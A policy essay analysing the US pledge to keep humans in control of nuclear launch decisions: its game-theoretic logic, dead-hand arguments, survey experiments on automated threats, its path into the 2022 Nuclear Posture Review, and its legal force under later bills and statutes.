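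The first two effects are easy to achieve, but neither changes how any country would launch its weapons. If the pledge reduces the danger of nuclear war, it must do so mainly by influencing other governments.

A rival might fear two kinds of AI-enabled surprise attack. In the first, an American machine launches missiles without anyone deciding to, which the pledge directly addresses. In the second, AI locates the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, and a president then orders a first strike. The pledge does nothing about this second fear, the one in Geist and Lohn's RAND study. Moscow and Beijing probably worry more about the second, since no public evidence suggests that the United States planned to let a machine launch its weapons.

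The recommendation also called for inviting other countries to make the same pledge. The commission thought governments would have less reason to automate their own nuclear forces if they were confident that others were not.

### What a government gives up

Chapter 4 seems to imply that the pledge would demand little of the United States, which would only be promising to continue what it already did. Two of the commission's advisers, Horowitz and Scharre, openly discussed how much such a pledge would demand in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They considered an agreement among nuclear powers to keep humans in control of launch decisions, and judged that a partner's cheating would do relatively little harm. They presumed that most states would sign only if the agreement already matched how they made such decisions.

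Suppose the United States and Russia both sign the pledge and Russia secretly builds an automated launch system. That system could malfunction and start a war, but this could also happen without a pledge. The United States would not have scrapped anything or cancelled anything it planned to build. Under a treaty limiting missile numbers, by contrast, a country that destroyed its missiles while its rival hid some would be weaker because it complied.

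Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar case in November 2022 in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (Kahn, 2022). She argued that nuclear powers had required a human decision for decades, so writing the practice down would concede nothing to an adversary. She added that no country yet used machine learning in its early warning, its nuclear command or its nuclear-armed platforms. She proposed a non-binding joint declaration by the five major nuclear powers, which they could revise as the technology changed.

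If every nuclear power already keeps humans in charge, a declaration changes nothing on the day they sign it. It matters later, when automation may look more attractive, which is why Kahn wanted agreement early. But the promise may be harder to keep by then, and a government will have to decide whether to honor it.

### Is this a prisoner's dilemma?

The commission wrote that joint pledges would respond to "a classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Here the selfish choice would be to automate nuclear launch rather than keep humans in charge.

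The claim can be checked with simple arithmetic. Each outcome gets a score from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for one of the countries, and *p* is the chance that its rival keeps humans in charge. The scores are invented, and their order matters most. The table compares the prisoner's dilemma with two other ways a government might rank the outcomes.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint always best |
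|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| This country automates alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| This country restrains alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected score from restraint | 1 + 2*p* | 1 + 3*p* | 2 + 2*p* |
| Expected score from automating | 2 + 2*p* | 2 + *p* | 1 + 2*p* |
| Better choice | Automate, at every *p* | Restrain if *p* is above 1/2 | Restrain, at every *p* |

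In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint scores 3 if the rival also restrains itself and 1 if it does not. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains itself, the expected score for restraint is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Automating scores 4 if the rival restrains itself and 2 if it does not, so its expected score is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, which is one point higher whatever the value of *p*. A government with these preferences would automate even if it were certain that its rival would not, so a reassuring pledge from its rival could not change its decision.

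In the assurance game, a government would prefer both sides to keep humans in charge but does not want to be the only one. If *p* is the chance it gives to its rival's restraint, restraint scores 1 + 3*p* and automating scores 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. At 0.4, the government expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from automating, so it automates. If a pledge raises its estimate to 0.6, the scores become 2.8 and 2.6, and it restrains. The pledge changes the government's choice only if it moves the estimate past one half. It makes no difference to the choice of a government that was already confident, or of one so suspicious that its estimate only rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

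The commission's own explanation fits the assurance game. It wrote that if countries were confident about each other, "they would have less incentive to develop such systems themselves". The commission needed that reassurance to change what governments do, and in a prisoner's dilemma reassurance alone cannot. The word "less" could still fit the original label of prisoner's dilemma, because confidence can reduce the incentive to automate there too. If automating alone scored 3.5 instead of 4 in the first column, the advantage of automating would be 1 − 0.5*p*, which shrinks as confidence grows. But it would never fall below half a point, so the government would still automate. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape the dilemma by punishing cheats, but they must be able to detect cheating, and the commission said nobody could verify these commitments.

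In the last column, a government wants humans in charge for its own reasons, as the United States seems to. Shanahan rejected an American dead hand without first asking what Russia was doing, and the commission wanted the United States to issue its statement whether or not anyone else did. Horowitz and Scharre were thinking of such governments when they wrote for CNAS that a country might not need to verify others' behavior before limiting its own.

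The commission's argument makes most sense if the United States would keep humans in control of nuclear use whatever its rivals did, and at least one rival would do the same if it were confident that the United States would. An American pledge could then help, provided the rival believed it.

### Would a rival believe it?

Honest and dishonest governments can make the pledge equally easily, so rivals learn little from it about which kind they face. A government that secretly planned to automate would also want its rivals to hold back, because in the assurance game it scores 3 if it automates alone and 2 if both sides automate. It therefore gains from reassuring them whether or not the reassurance is true. Game theorists call a pledge like this cheap talk.

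Governments also disagree about what the promise means, or have not said. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because it comes with no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms. A country can't easily accuse a rival of breaking a rule that neither has defined.

One reply is that a government would have more to lose by breaking a formal public commitment, even one that was easy to make. Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argue this in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), though they accept that an agreement against automated launch might be impossible to verify. They would prefer a legally binding agreement that each signatory also wrote into its domestic law. That is much more than the commission requested, since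 a government that went back on a statement in a posture review would risk only its reputation.

A pledge might also influence decisions within the government that makes it. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out in their CNAS report that officials who want to limit a risky use of AI can cite a public statement of principle in arguments with colleagues. If an officer proposed an automated launch system ten years later, opponents could say that the proposal contradicted declared policy. This benefit doesn't depend on whether Moscow believes the pledge. But Horowitz and Scharre also warned that a statement plainly at odds with a country's conduct can damage its credibility and the norm the statement was meant to support.

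Governments can make their pledges more credible by giving something up. Horowitz and Scharre's second nuclear proposal was to keep people aboard every bomber, submarine or other reusable platform that carries nuclear weapons. According to Kahn, the US Air Force has indicated that its new B-21 bomber, which can fly with or without a crew, will carry nuclear weapons only when crewed. This gives up a real military advantage. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an uncrewed bomber that refueled in the air might stay up for weeks or months. The decision is therefore somewhat better evidence of American intentions than a statement about authorization, although the presence of a crew does not prove that a human gave the order to attack.

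### The case for a dead hand

The pledge may require some governments to give up a useful deterrent. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged in the CNAS report that automated retaliation has "a strategic logic under some circumstances". They had in mind decapitation, a first strike that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. If a machine would retaliate anyway, an enemy has less to gain by striking first.

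Such a machine might even make leaders more patient. If a warning system reports, perhaps wrongly, that twenty missiles are heading for the capital, a leader with a dead hand can wait for the first explosions, knowing that retaliation will follow even if he dies. Without one, he may have only a few minutes to choose between firing on a possible false alarm and perhaps losing the chance to fire at all. Horowitz and Scharre therefore warned that an agreement to renounce dead hands could increase the temptation to strike first or to launch on a false warning.

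This is a serious argument, but it supports only a system that waits to act until nuclear weapons have exploded on its country's territory and it has lost contact with the leadership. Such a system could relieve the pressure on a leader. A system that launches when radars and satellites indicate incoming missiles would make false alarms more dangerous, because nobody could reject a mistaken warning. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated a warning of American missiles as a malfunction. An automatic system of this kind might have launched.

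Machine learning would not remove that danger. Engineers would have to train a system on simulated nuclear attacks, because there are hardly any real ones to learn from, as Horowitz points out. An enemy might also break into the system. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some teams could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with that advantage launched a nuclear attack. A dead hand is meant to deter a first strike, but it might therefore encourage one if an enemy thinks it can disable the system.

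A government that fears decapitation can also authorize officers in advance to retaliate if they lose contact with the capital. By most accounts, the Soviet dead hand ultimately relied on officers in this way. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. An officer with this authority might launch by mistake or against the leadership's wishes. But delegation leaves the decision with a human, so a country could accept the pledge and still prepare to retaliate after losing its leaders.

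A deeper problem for the commission's argument is that a leader who fears decapitation is afraid of the incoming missiles and cares little whether a person or a computer ordered the attack. Even if he were certain that the United States would keep humans in charge, he might still want a dead hand. His preferences would then look like the first column of the table, where reassurance about the rival's command system doesn't help.

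Horowitz argues that the most important factor is a state's confidence that enough of its forces would survive a first strike to hit back. The more confident it is, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI. He says there is not yet enough evidence to test this, since countries are only beginning to bring AI into their nuclear systems. He also doubts that AI will soon expose the forces that states expect to survive a first strike. A mobile missile launcher may have moved by the time a strike arrives, and small underwater drones would struggle to follow submarines continuously. Still, a government acts on what it believes about its own forces, and it may be more frightened than the technology warrants.

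If Horowitz is right, helping rivals feel secure about their retaliatory forces would do more to discourage a dead hand than a statement about who can order American nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China's arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. American officials have many reasons to dislike that growth, but by Horowitz's reasoning it could make China less tempted to automate its retaliation.

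### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into backing down. A nuclear-armed opponent is difficult to threaten because it knows that carrying out the threat would probably bring retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because the other driver sees that only he can prevent the crash. Handing a nuclear threat to a computer could have the same effect.

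In a 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre listed a claim to have built an unstoppable dead hand among the declarations that would not be credible. Horowitz and Schwartz later tested a version of the idea. They released their results as a preprint in May 2025 and published them in International Organization in January 2026.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, humans kept control over the launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence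 had confirmed Putin's order.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one of Members of Parliament. They randomly assigned each member of the public one of the two threats. Because there were few MPs, each saw both threats, in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
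|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing Putin's red line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

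In the first sample, 20 percent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. The automated threat in that sample included a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and the matching sentence in the other version for the later samples, because a real system might include an override.

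The MPs thought Russia about equally likely to carry out either threat, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimate when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with it. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. With 117 respondents, the nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten people.

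Most of the pressure came from making the threat explicit. The preprint includes a baseline in which Putin warned NATO against attacking but did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz found that, compared with this baseline, the explicit human-controlled threat raised MPs' opposition to crossing the red line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and the automated threat raised it by 0.56. A government could therefore get about two-thirds of the effect from an explicit threat without automation.

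A real government would also have to convince its opponent that the machine existed. In the experiment's scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed that it did. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state would be unlikely to share its source code and might bluff. They think a reasonable chance that the system is real could be enough to worry an opponent. That is plausible, but their surveys did not vary how certain respondents were, so the results don't test it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects they found as "meaningful but modest".

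Even a modest advantage from automating complicates the claim that a government gives up nothing by making the pledge. In the last column of the earlier table, restraint is always best. If the chance to intimidate a rival raises the score for automating alone from 3 to 5, restraint still scores 2 + 2*p*, but automating now scores 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Automating becomes the better choice once *p* is above one half. The preferences are now those of the game of chicken, and reassuring a government that its rival will keep humans in charge gives it more reason to automate.

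The survey results are too small to suggest that many governments hold this view. Leaders also have a strong reason to avoid such a machine, because they usually want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates. A leader who is losing a war and willing to gamble might be an exception, but a pledge that is easy to make would probably not restrain that leader.

### If Russian and Chinese promises are empty

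The commission sought a nuclear promise from Russia and China although it expected their promises on autonomous weapons to be empty. One reason for the difference is that the United States would give up little by making the nuclear pledge. If it banned its autonomous weapons and Russia cheated, American forces could be at a disadvantage in an ordinary war. But the United States wants humans in charge of its nuclear launches anyway, so it can accept a Russian promise to do the same without trusting it.

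But an empty promise is not useful, even if it does the United States little harm, because it would give the country no confidence in its rivals. The commission could have argued that Russia and China have a stronger interest in keeping a nuclear promise, since an accidental launch could destroy them too. But by 2021 the commission was unsure that they shared US concerns.

The commission argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail to put pressure on the states most likely to misuse them, yet it proposed a pressure campaign over the nuclear pledge. Here, the pledge's modest demands better justify the different treatment. A government can give respectable military reasons for keeping a useful weapon, but it will find it harder to explain why it won't promise to do what it says it already does. Even so, a refusal would not prove that it wanted a system that could launch nuclear weapons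 automatically.

Verification matters less when a government wants to intimidate its neighbors with an automated threat, because it has to tell them about it. If it had pledged to keep humans in charge, it would be breaking that pledge in public, and other countries would not need inspectors to find out. But a pledge would do little to stop a government from secretly building a dead hand as insurance against decapitation.

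## How did the pledge enter the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review?

Almost nobody opposed the nuclear recommendation in 2021, and few people paid it much attention, because the argument was about the rest of the chapter. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) covered the commissioners' two-day public discussion of their draft in January for Reuters. The story was about the commissioners' refusal to support a ban on autonomous weapons and gave the nuclear passage one sentence. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, likewise presented the passage as an exception to the commission's opposition to a ban.

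The loudest critics were from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, said that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races". The Next Web (2021) reported that when the final report came out, the campaign's spokesman, Noel Sharkey, complained that the commissioners had gone ahead despite warnings from senior AI scientists. Both objected to the commission's support for autonomous weapons, not its nuclear proposal.

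An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, written from the viewpoint of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that "almost everyone agrees" on excluding autonomous nuclear weapons and then discussed what other limits were needed. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon doesn't choose a specific target, and so doesn't know exactly whom or what it will strike, or where or when. The article called for strict limits on the types of autonomous weapons armies use and the situations in which they use them, and for people to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off. It also suggested ruling out autonomous weapons that target people directly. The commission had proposed a firm limit only for nuclear weapons, and the United States had no plans to violate that limit.

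Arms control specialists had a more direct interest in the nuclear passage. According to Klare, the Arms Control Association arranged an informal meeting between some of them and commission representatives on 24 November 2020. The specialists insisted on human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons, and asked for automated tripwires and for talks with Russia and China. Klare wrote that the commission took up all these requests "in one form or another". The idea of human control over nuclear use can't have come from that meeting, since the commission had published it a year earlier, but the tripwires may have.

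### The drafting of the review

The Biden administration probably finished most of its Nuclear Posture Review within about a year of the commission's report. Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* (2022) that the Pentagon coordinated the review and the president approved it. He had briefed the Pentagon's working group for the review in November 2021. He complained that the administration had delayed the public version of the classified review for nearly seven months, which suggests that the classified version was ready by about the end of March 2022. The public version came out on 27 October, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022).

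The known disputes during the drafting were about when the United States might use nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2022) reported that, according to General Anthony Cotton, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command, some officials wanted tighter limits but eventually backed down. The administration rejected a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and declined to declare that their sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack. No dispute over human control has become public. Kimball did not mention the human-control sentence in his analysis of the review, although his association had arranged the 2020 meeting where specialists asked for such a rule.

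ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* contains the closest thing to an insider's account. One speaker said that the people who drafted the review, and the leaders who approved it, wanted to make sure it included language on AI and nuclear policy, and that think tanks and academics had by then been discussing the subject for several years. The speaker deferred to a colleague who had been more involved, so the account may be partly second-hand. It is still good evidence that officials had AI in mind, although the sentence they published doesn't show this.

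### Britain, France and the joint paper

Britain made its own pledge first, in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2022). The ministry promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however Britain used AI in its strategic systems, and "strongly" encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. This pledge came closer to the commission's request than anything the United States published that year, because it named AI and asked other governments to follow.

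The United States made its pledge the next month in a joint paper with France and the United Kingdom, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). The paper set out their position for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It is dated 29 July 2022, though later accounts often give August, when the conference met in New York. The three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in the actions critical to a decision on nuclear use, and described this as "consistent with long-standing policy".

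The joint paper and the American review share too much wording for coincidence. Both describe the nuclear powers as having a "special charge to be responsible custodians" of their weapons. They also promise procedures that allow "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action", and apply human control to "all actions critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision. The same American officials probably worked on both texts, or at least consulted one while writing the other.

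It is hard to tell which text borrowed from the other. The joint paper came out three months before the public review, but the classified review was probably ready about four months before the paper. American officials may have offered their allies a sentence they had already written for the review. Or the three governments may have agreed on the wording over the summer, and the Pentagon may then have added it to the public version.

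### The three wordings

The table compares the two 2022 texts with the recommendation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Both texts differ from the recommendation in what they cover and what they omit.

| | Commission, March 2021 | Joint paper, July 2022 | Review, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of humans | Only they may authorize nuclear use | "Control and involvement" | A human "in the loop" |
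| Actions covered | Authorization | Those "critical to informing and executing" a government's decisions | Those "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions |
| Decisions to end nuclear use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| AI | Named and excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Other countries | United States should press them for the same pledge | Offered as something the conference could endorse | No request for the same pledge |

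Shanahan (2025), the general who had rejected an American dead hand in 2019, cited the joint paper's omission of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* as one reason to call the international consensus an agreement "in principle rather than in practice". The omission has an advantage, because the rule also covers crude machines that use no AI, but it makes the pledge much less visible as a statement about AI.

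The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) also puts the human-control sentence in an inconspicuous place, at the end of a long paragraph about accidental and unauthorized launches. The paragraph first gives assurances that American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that in the most plausible scenarios a president would have time for full deliberation. A foreign official looking for the American position on AI could easily read the human-control sentence as one more assurance about safety procedures.

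### From detection to launch under the review's wording

The commission's wording covered only step 4 of the launch sequence, the president's decision. The review's wording covers actions before and after that decision, which makes it considerably stronger in some places.

The difference is clearest at step 2, where officers assess whether an attack is real. Few actions are more critical to informing a president than telling him that his country is under attack, so the review's wording would require a person to be involved in that judgment, as the NORAD commander is now. The commission's wording left it open to software alone.

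Step 1 is hard to reconcile with the pledge because a satellite detects a rocket's heat automatically, and that signal may be the most important information in the whole sequence. If detection counts as a separate critical action, the United States was already breaking its pledge when it made it. The pledge makes sense only if detection and assessment count as one action, in which a person checks the signal before it becomes a warning to the president.

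The briefing at step 3 plainly informs the president. Software could still draft the strike options and estimate the casualties, as long as a person stood somewhere between the software and the president. But it is unclear how much that person would have to do. A 2012 Pentagon definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, describes weapons that need a human operator to select and authorize specific targets. That definition fits a missile crew reasonably well, but it gives little guidance about a general who reads out a casualty estimate he has no time to check.

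The review's sentence only implies that a human must make the decision at step 4, by referring to "decisions by the President". It explicitly puts humans only into the actions before and after that decision. The wording is narrower than the commission's "only human beings" in one respect, because it covers only the president's decisions and so arguably would not apply if a general with delegated authority ordered a strike.

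The wording matters most in practice at steps 5 and 6, when the command center sends the order and crews launch the weapons. These actions execute the president's decision, so the United States could not replace all of its missile crews with a machine without breaking the pledge. The wording also rules out a dead hand that a leader switches on in advance. Even if switching it on counted as authorization, a person would still have to take part in the launch, because the launch is itself a critical action.

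However, the pledge is to keep "a human" in the loop, and one may be enough. The Pentagon could replace a missile squadron's ten launch officers with one officer and a computer without violating the pledge's wording, though it would lose a safeguard against one person's error or malice.

The review also covers the president's decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. If a president ordered a strike and then agreed to a ceasefire while some bombers were still on their way, people would have to be involved in passing on the order to turn back, just as they were with the order to attack. The drafters may have followed existing doctrine. According to Shanahan, directing nuclear forces includes carrying out decisions about the "execution, termination, destruction, and disablement" of weapons.

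### What counts as critical?

The pledge's meaning depends heavily on the word "critical", which the U.S. Department of Defense did not define. Elsewhere in the review, the department lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control: detecting and characterizing attacks, planning, holding decision-making conferences, receiving and executing the president's orders, and directing the forces. It does not say which actions within these functions need a human.

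The problem can arise in planning, when a program helps military planners choose targets or match weapons to them long before a crisis. Years later, a president might pick one of the resulting options. The program would have had a large effect on the president's order, but an official could argue that nothing done years earlier was critical to the decision, or that a planner's signature had put a human in the loop.

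Intelligence is harder still, because much of it comes from outside the nuclear command system. Shanahan gives the example of the image-recognition models in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. Suppose such a model's output wrongly indicates that an enemy's mobile missile launchers have left their base. An analyst includes this in a summary, a second analyst cites the summary, and by the time the claim reaches the president, it sounds like an established fact. Nobody would have classed the original image search as critical, and the president might not know that AI was involved.

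The review also promises "advanced decision support technology" for the command system, without saying whether this means AI. This is compatible with the pledge, since software can advise a person who remains in the loop, but the review does not say how much of the advice may come from software. *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (CNAS, 2023) called the pledge a valuable first step but insufficient, because such commitments depend on time and circumstance.

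### What the Pentagon left out

The commission wanted the American statement to start a campaign for matching pledges, but the review does not ask other governments for such pledges. The Pentagon did use the review to make other demands of foreign governments. The review calls on all nuclear-armed states to declare or maintain a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests, and urges countries that have not stopped producing fissile material for weapons, including China, to stop immediately.

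The review proposes talks with China on emerging technologies, crisis communications and reducing risks, but does not list human control as a topic. That omission does not prove that the administration had dropped the idea, since American diplomats could have raised it in those talks or in private. But the administration did not use the review to publicly press Beijing or Moscow on the issue.

The joint paper went slightly further. In it, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they were ready to work with others on measures that the treaty conference could endorse, such as the pledge on human control. That was an invitation of sorts to Russia and China, which both belong to the treaty, although the three countries also condemned Russia's "reckless nuclear actions" in its war against Ukraine in the paper's opening paragraph. In January 2022, before the invasion, the leaders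 of all five nuclear powers in the treaty had jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but only three of the five countries joined the paper in July.

### Did the commission cause the pledge?

The best evidence for the commission's influence is that its request named the Nuclear Posture Review, and a pledge then appeared there. The request was also recent and public, so the officials the ChinaTalk speaker described, who wanted language on AI in the review, would have had good reason to know about it.

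At least two people from the commission were also in a position to carry the idea into government, though no public document shows that either worked on the sentence. Jason Matheny, one of the fifteen commissioners, joined the White House in March 2021 to work on technology and national security and was there while the Pentagon was drafting the review. He left in 2022 to run RAND. Michael Horowitz, a former adviser to the commission, joined the Pentagon in 2022 to direct its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. He arrived before the public version of the review came out, but perhaps too late to influence the classified one.

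The commission may not have made much difference. The pledge restated existing policy, and Shanahan had publicly ruled out AI in nuclear command and control in 2019. Britain was preparing its own pledge, and the Arms Control Association's director had access to the Pentagon's working group, though he has not said whether he raised human control there. An official drafting the review could have taken the idea from any of these sources.

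The wording also suggests that the pledge did not come from the commission. Drafters who started from its recommendation would probably have kept the verb "authorize" or the reference to AI, but the pledge contains neither. It uses "human in the loop", which is not in the recommendation, and extends the rule to warning, execution and the end of nuclear use. This is not conclusive, because officials and lawyers rewrite the advice they receive. But the pledge seems to have been written by people thinking about how nuclear command operates, and its wording is closest to that of the joint paper.

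No official text establishes whether the commission's recommendation led to the pledge. Neither the review nor the joint paper cites the commission, and the public record contains no testimony from an official involved that credits it. The Arms Control Association mentions the recommendation in its survey of national pledges but does not claim that it led to them. The review's omission is only weak evidence against a link, because posture reviews seldom explain where their wording came from. The review credits Congress for an independent study of nuclear safety on the same page, but Congress had ordered that study by law.

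The commission probably helped to make AI a subject that the drafters felt they should address. But the sentence would probably have been included anyway, because many other people wanted something similar and it required little of the Pentagon. Knowing when the sentence was added would help to establish its source. If it was already in the classified version in March 2022, the British strategy and the joint paper came out too late to be its source, and the commission's report is a somewhat more likely one. If officials added it that summer, it more likely came from the negotiations with Britain and France.

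## What legal force does the US pledge have today?

The pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review has no legal force of its own. It guides officials only as long as the president and the secretary of defense want it to, and a later administration can replace or ignore the review. In December 2024, Congress made human involvement in nuclear launches US policy by statute, but the statute does not forbid anything. A Senate bill contains a prohibition, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

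These texts differ in legal force. A posture review announces what the government intends to do. A presidential directive is an order that departments must obey until a president withdraws it. A statute can bind the president too, but only if it contains a command, such as a ban on spending. The table shows what a president or the Pentagon would have to do under each text to let a machine order a nuclear strike.

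| Text | Status in December 2026 | What the change would take |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Most recent formal review | A new policy decision, with no vote in Congress |
| Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 | Never enacted | Under the bill, probably an act of Congress, though its definitions left a gap |
| White House framework, October 2024 | Doubtful | A new presidential directive |
| Section 1638, defense act for fiscal 2025 | Law | No legal step, though the change would go against stated policy |
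| Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 | Not yet law | Under the bill, an act of Congress |

### The 2023 bill

In spring 2023 two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, introduced companion bills. Markey's text, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023), would have banned federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapons system "that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. Markey quoted both the commission's recommendation and the review's sentence in the bill's findings, so the commission's influence on the bill is documented, unlike its influence on the review.

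Markey defined meaningful human control as control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the "time, location, and manner of use". That definition would probably have ruled out a dead hand system that a leader switches on in advance, because the machine would determine when to fire. The commission's wording had left open whether such a system was acceptable.

But the bill also had a gap. It applied only to autonomous weapons systems as the Pentagon defines them, meaning systems that select and engage targets on their own. A program could receive a warning, pick one of the prepared strike options and send the order to missile crews, who would turn their keys as usual. The program would have made the decision that belongs to the president, yet the Pentagon could argue that it is not a weapons system at all, and that human planners chose the targets years earlier. Markey did add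 that AI should not make "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", but only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that is not legally binding.

The House bill went to two committees on 26 April 2023 and got no further, according to LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

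Markey also cited a February 2023 declaration on military AI in which the State Department urged all states to maintain human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. The declaration was not binding, and the department dropped the sentence on nuclear decisions from the revised version it published in November.

### The October 2024 framework

The Biden White House issued a framework on AI in national security in October 2024, together with a presidential memorandum. The framework prohibited departments from using AI to remove a human from the loop in the actions covered by the 2022 review's pledge. It described those actions in almost the same words as the review, but it named AI and gave departments an order, whereas the review described what the United States would do.

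While that order applied, a defense secretary who automated nuclear authorization would have been disobeying the president. But the order could not stop a president from allowing such automation, because he could replace the order without asking Congress.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum. On 5 June 2026 he issued his own national security memorandum, NSPM-11. It gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced AI models (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). After these changes, the 2024 prohibition may no longer be in force.

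### Section 1638

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 became law on 23 December 2024, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2024). AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the act's text on nuclear weapons, which makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy covers the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

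The section's "should not" is advice, and Congress attached no spending ban, penalty or duty to report. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, overstates its force by describing it as ensuring that final authorization "remains firmly under human control".

The section also protects the wrong step for that purpose. It mentions only human actions that carry out a president's decision, such as authenticating the order and turning the keys at steps 5 and 6. Those actions would all still take place if a program chose a strike and human crews launched it. Congress plainly assumed that the president would make the decision, but it did not require that. It also did not require a person to judge whether a warning is real, which the 2022 review seems to require. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as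 a way to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient.

Still, section 1638 is harder to remove than the review's sentence, because only Congress can repeal it. Officials could cite either the section or the pledge against an automated launch system, though a court would be unlikely to enforce the section.

### The defense acts for fiscal 2026 and 2027

None of the five AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues single out in the fiscal 2026 act deals with nuclear authorization. The closest is section 1061, which concerns Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements for a weapon, it must tell Congress within 30 days and explain why. If the Pentagon treated an automated nuclear launcher as an autonomous weapon and waived the usual review, lawmakers would learn of the waiver only afterwards, and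 the section gives them no power to stop it.

Section 1535 of the same act created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for advanced AI. Its report is due on 31 January 2027 and must include guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". The committee could restate the nuclear pledge in the report, though Congress did not ask it to.

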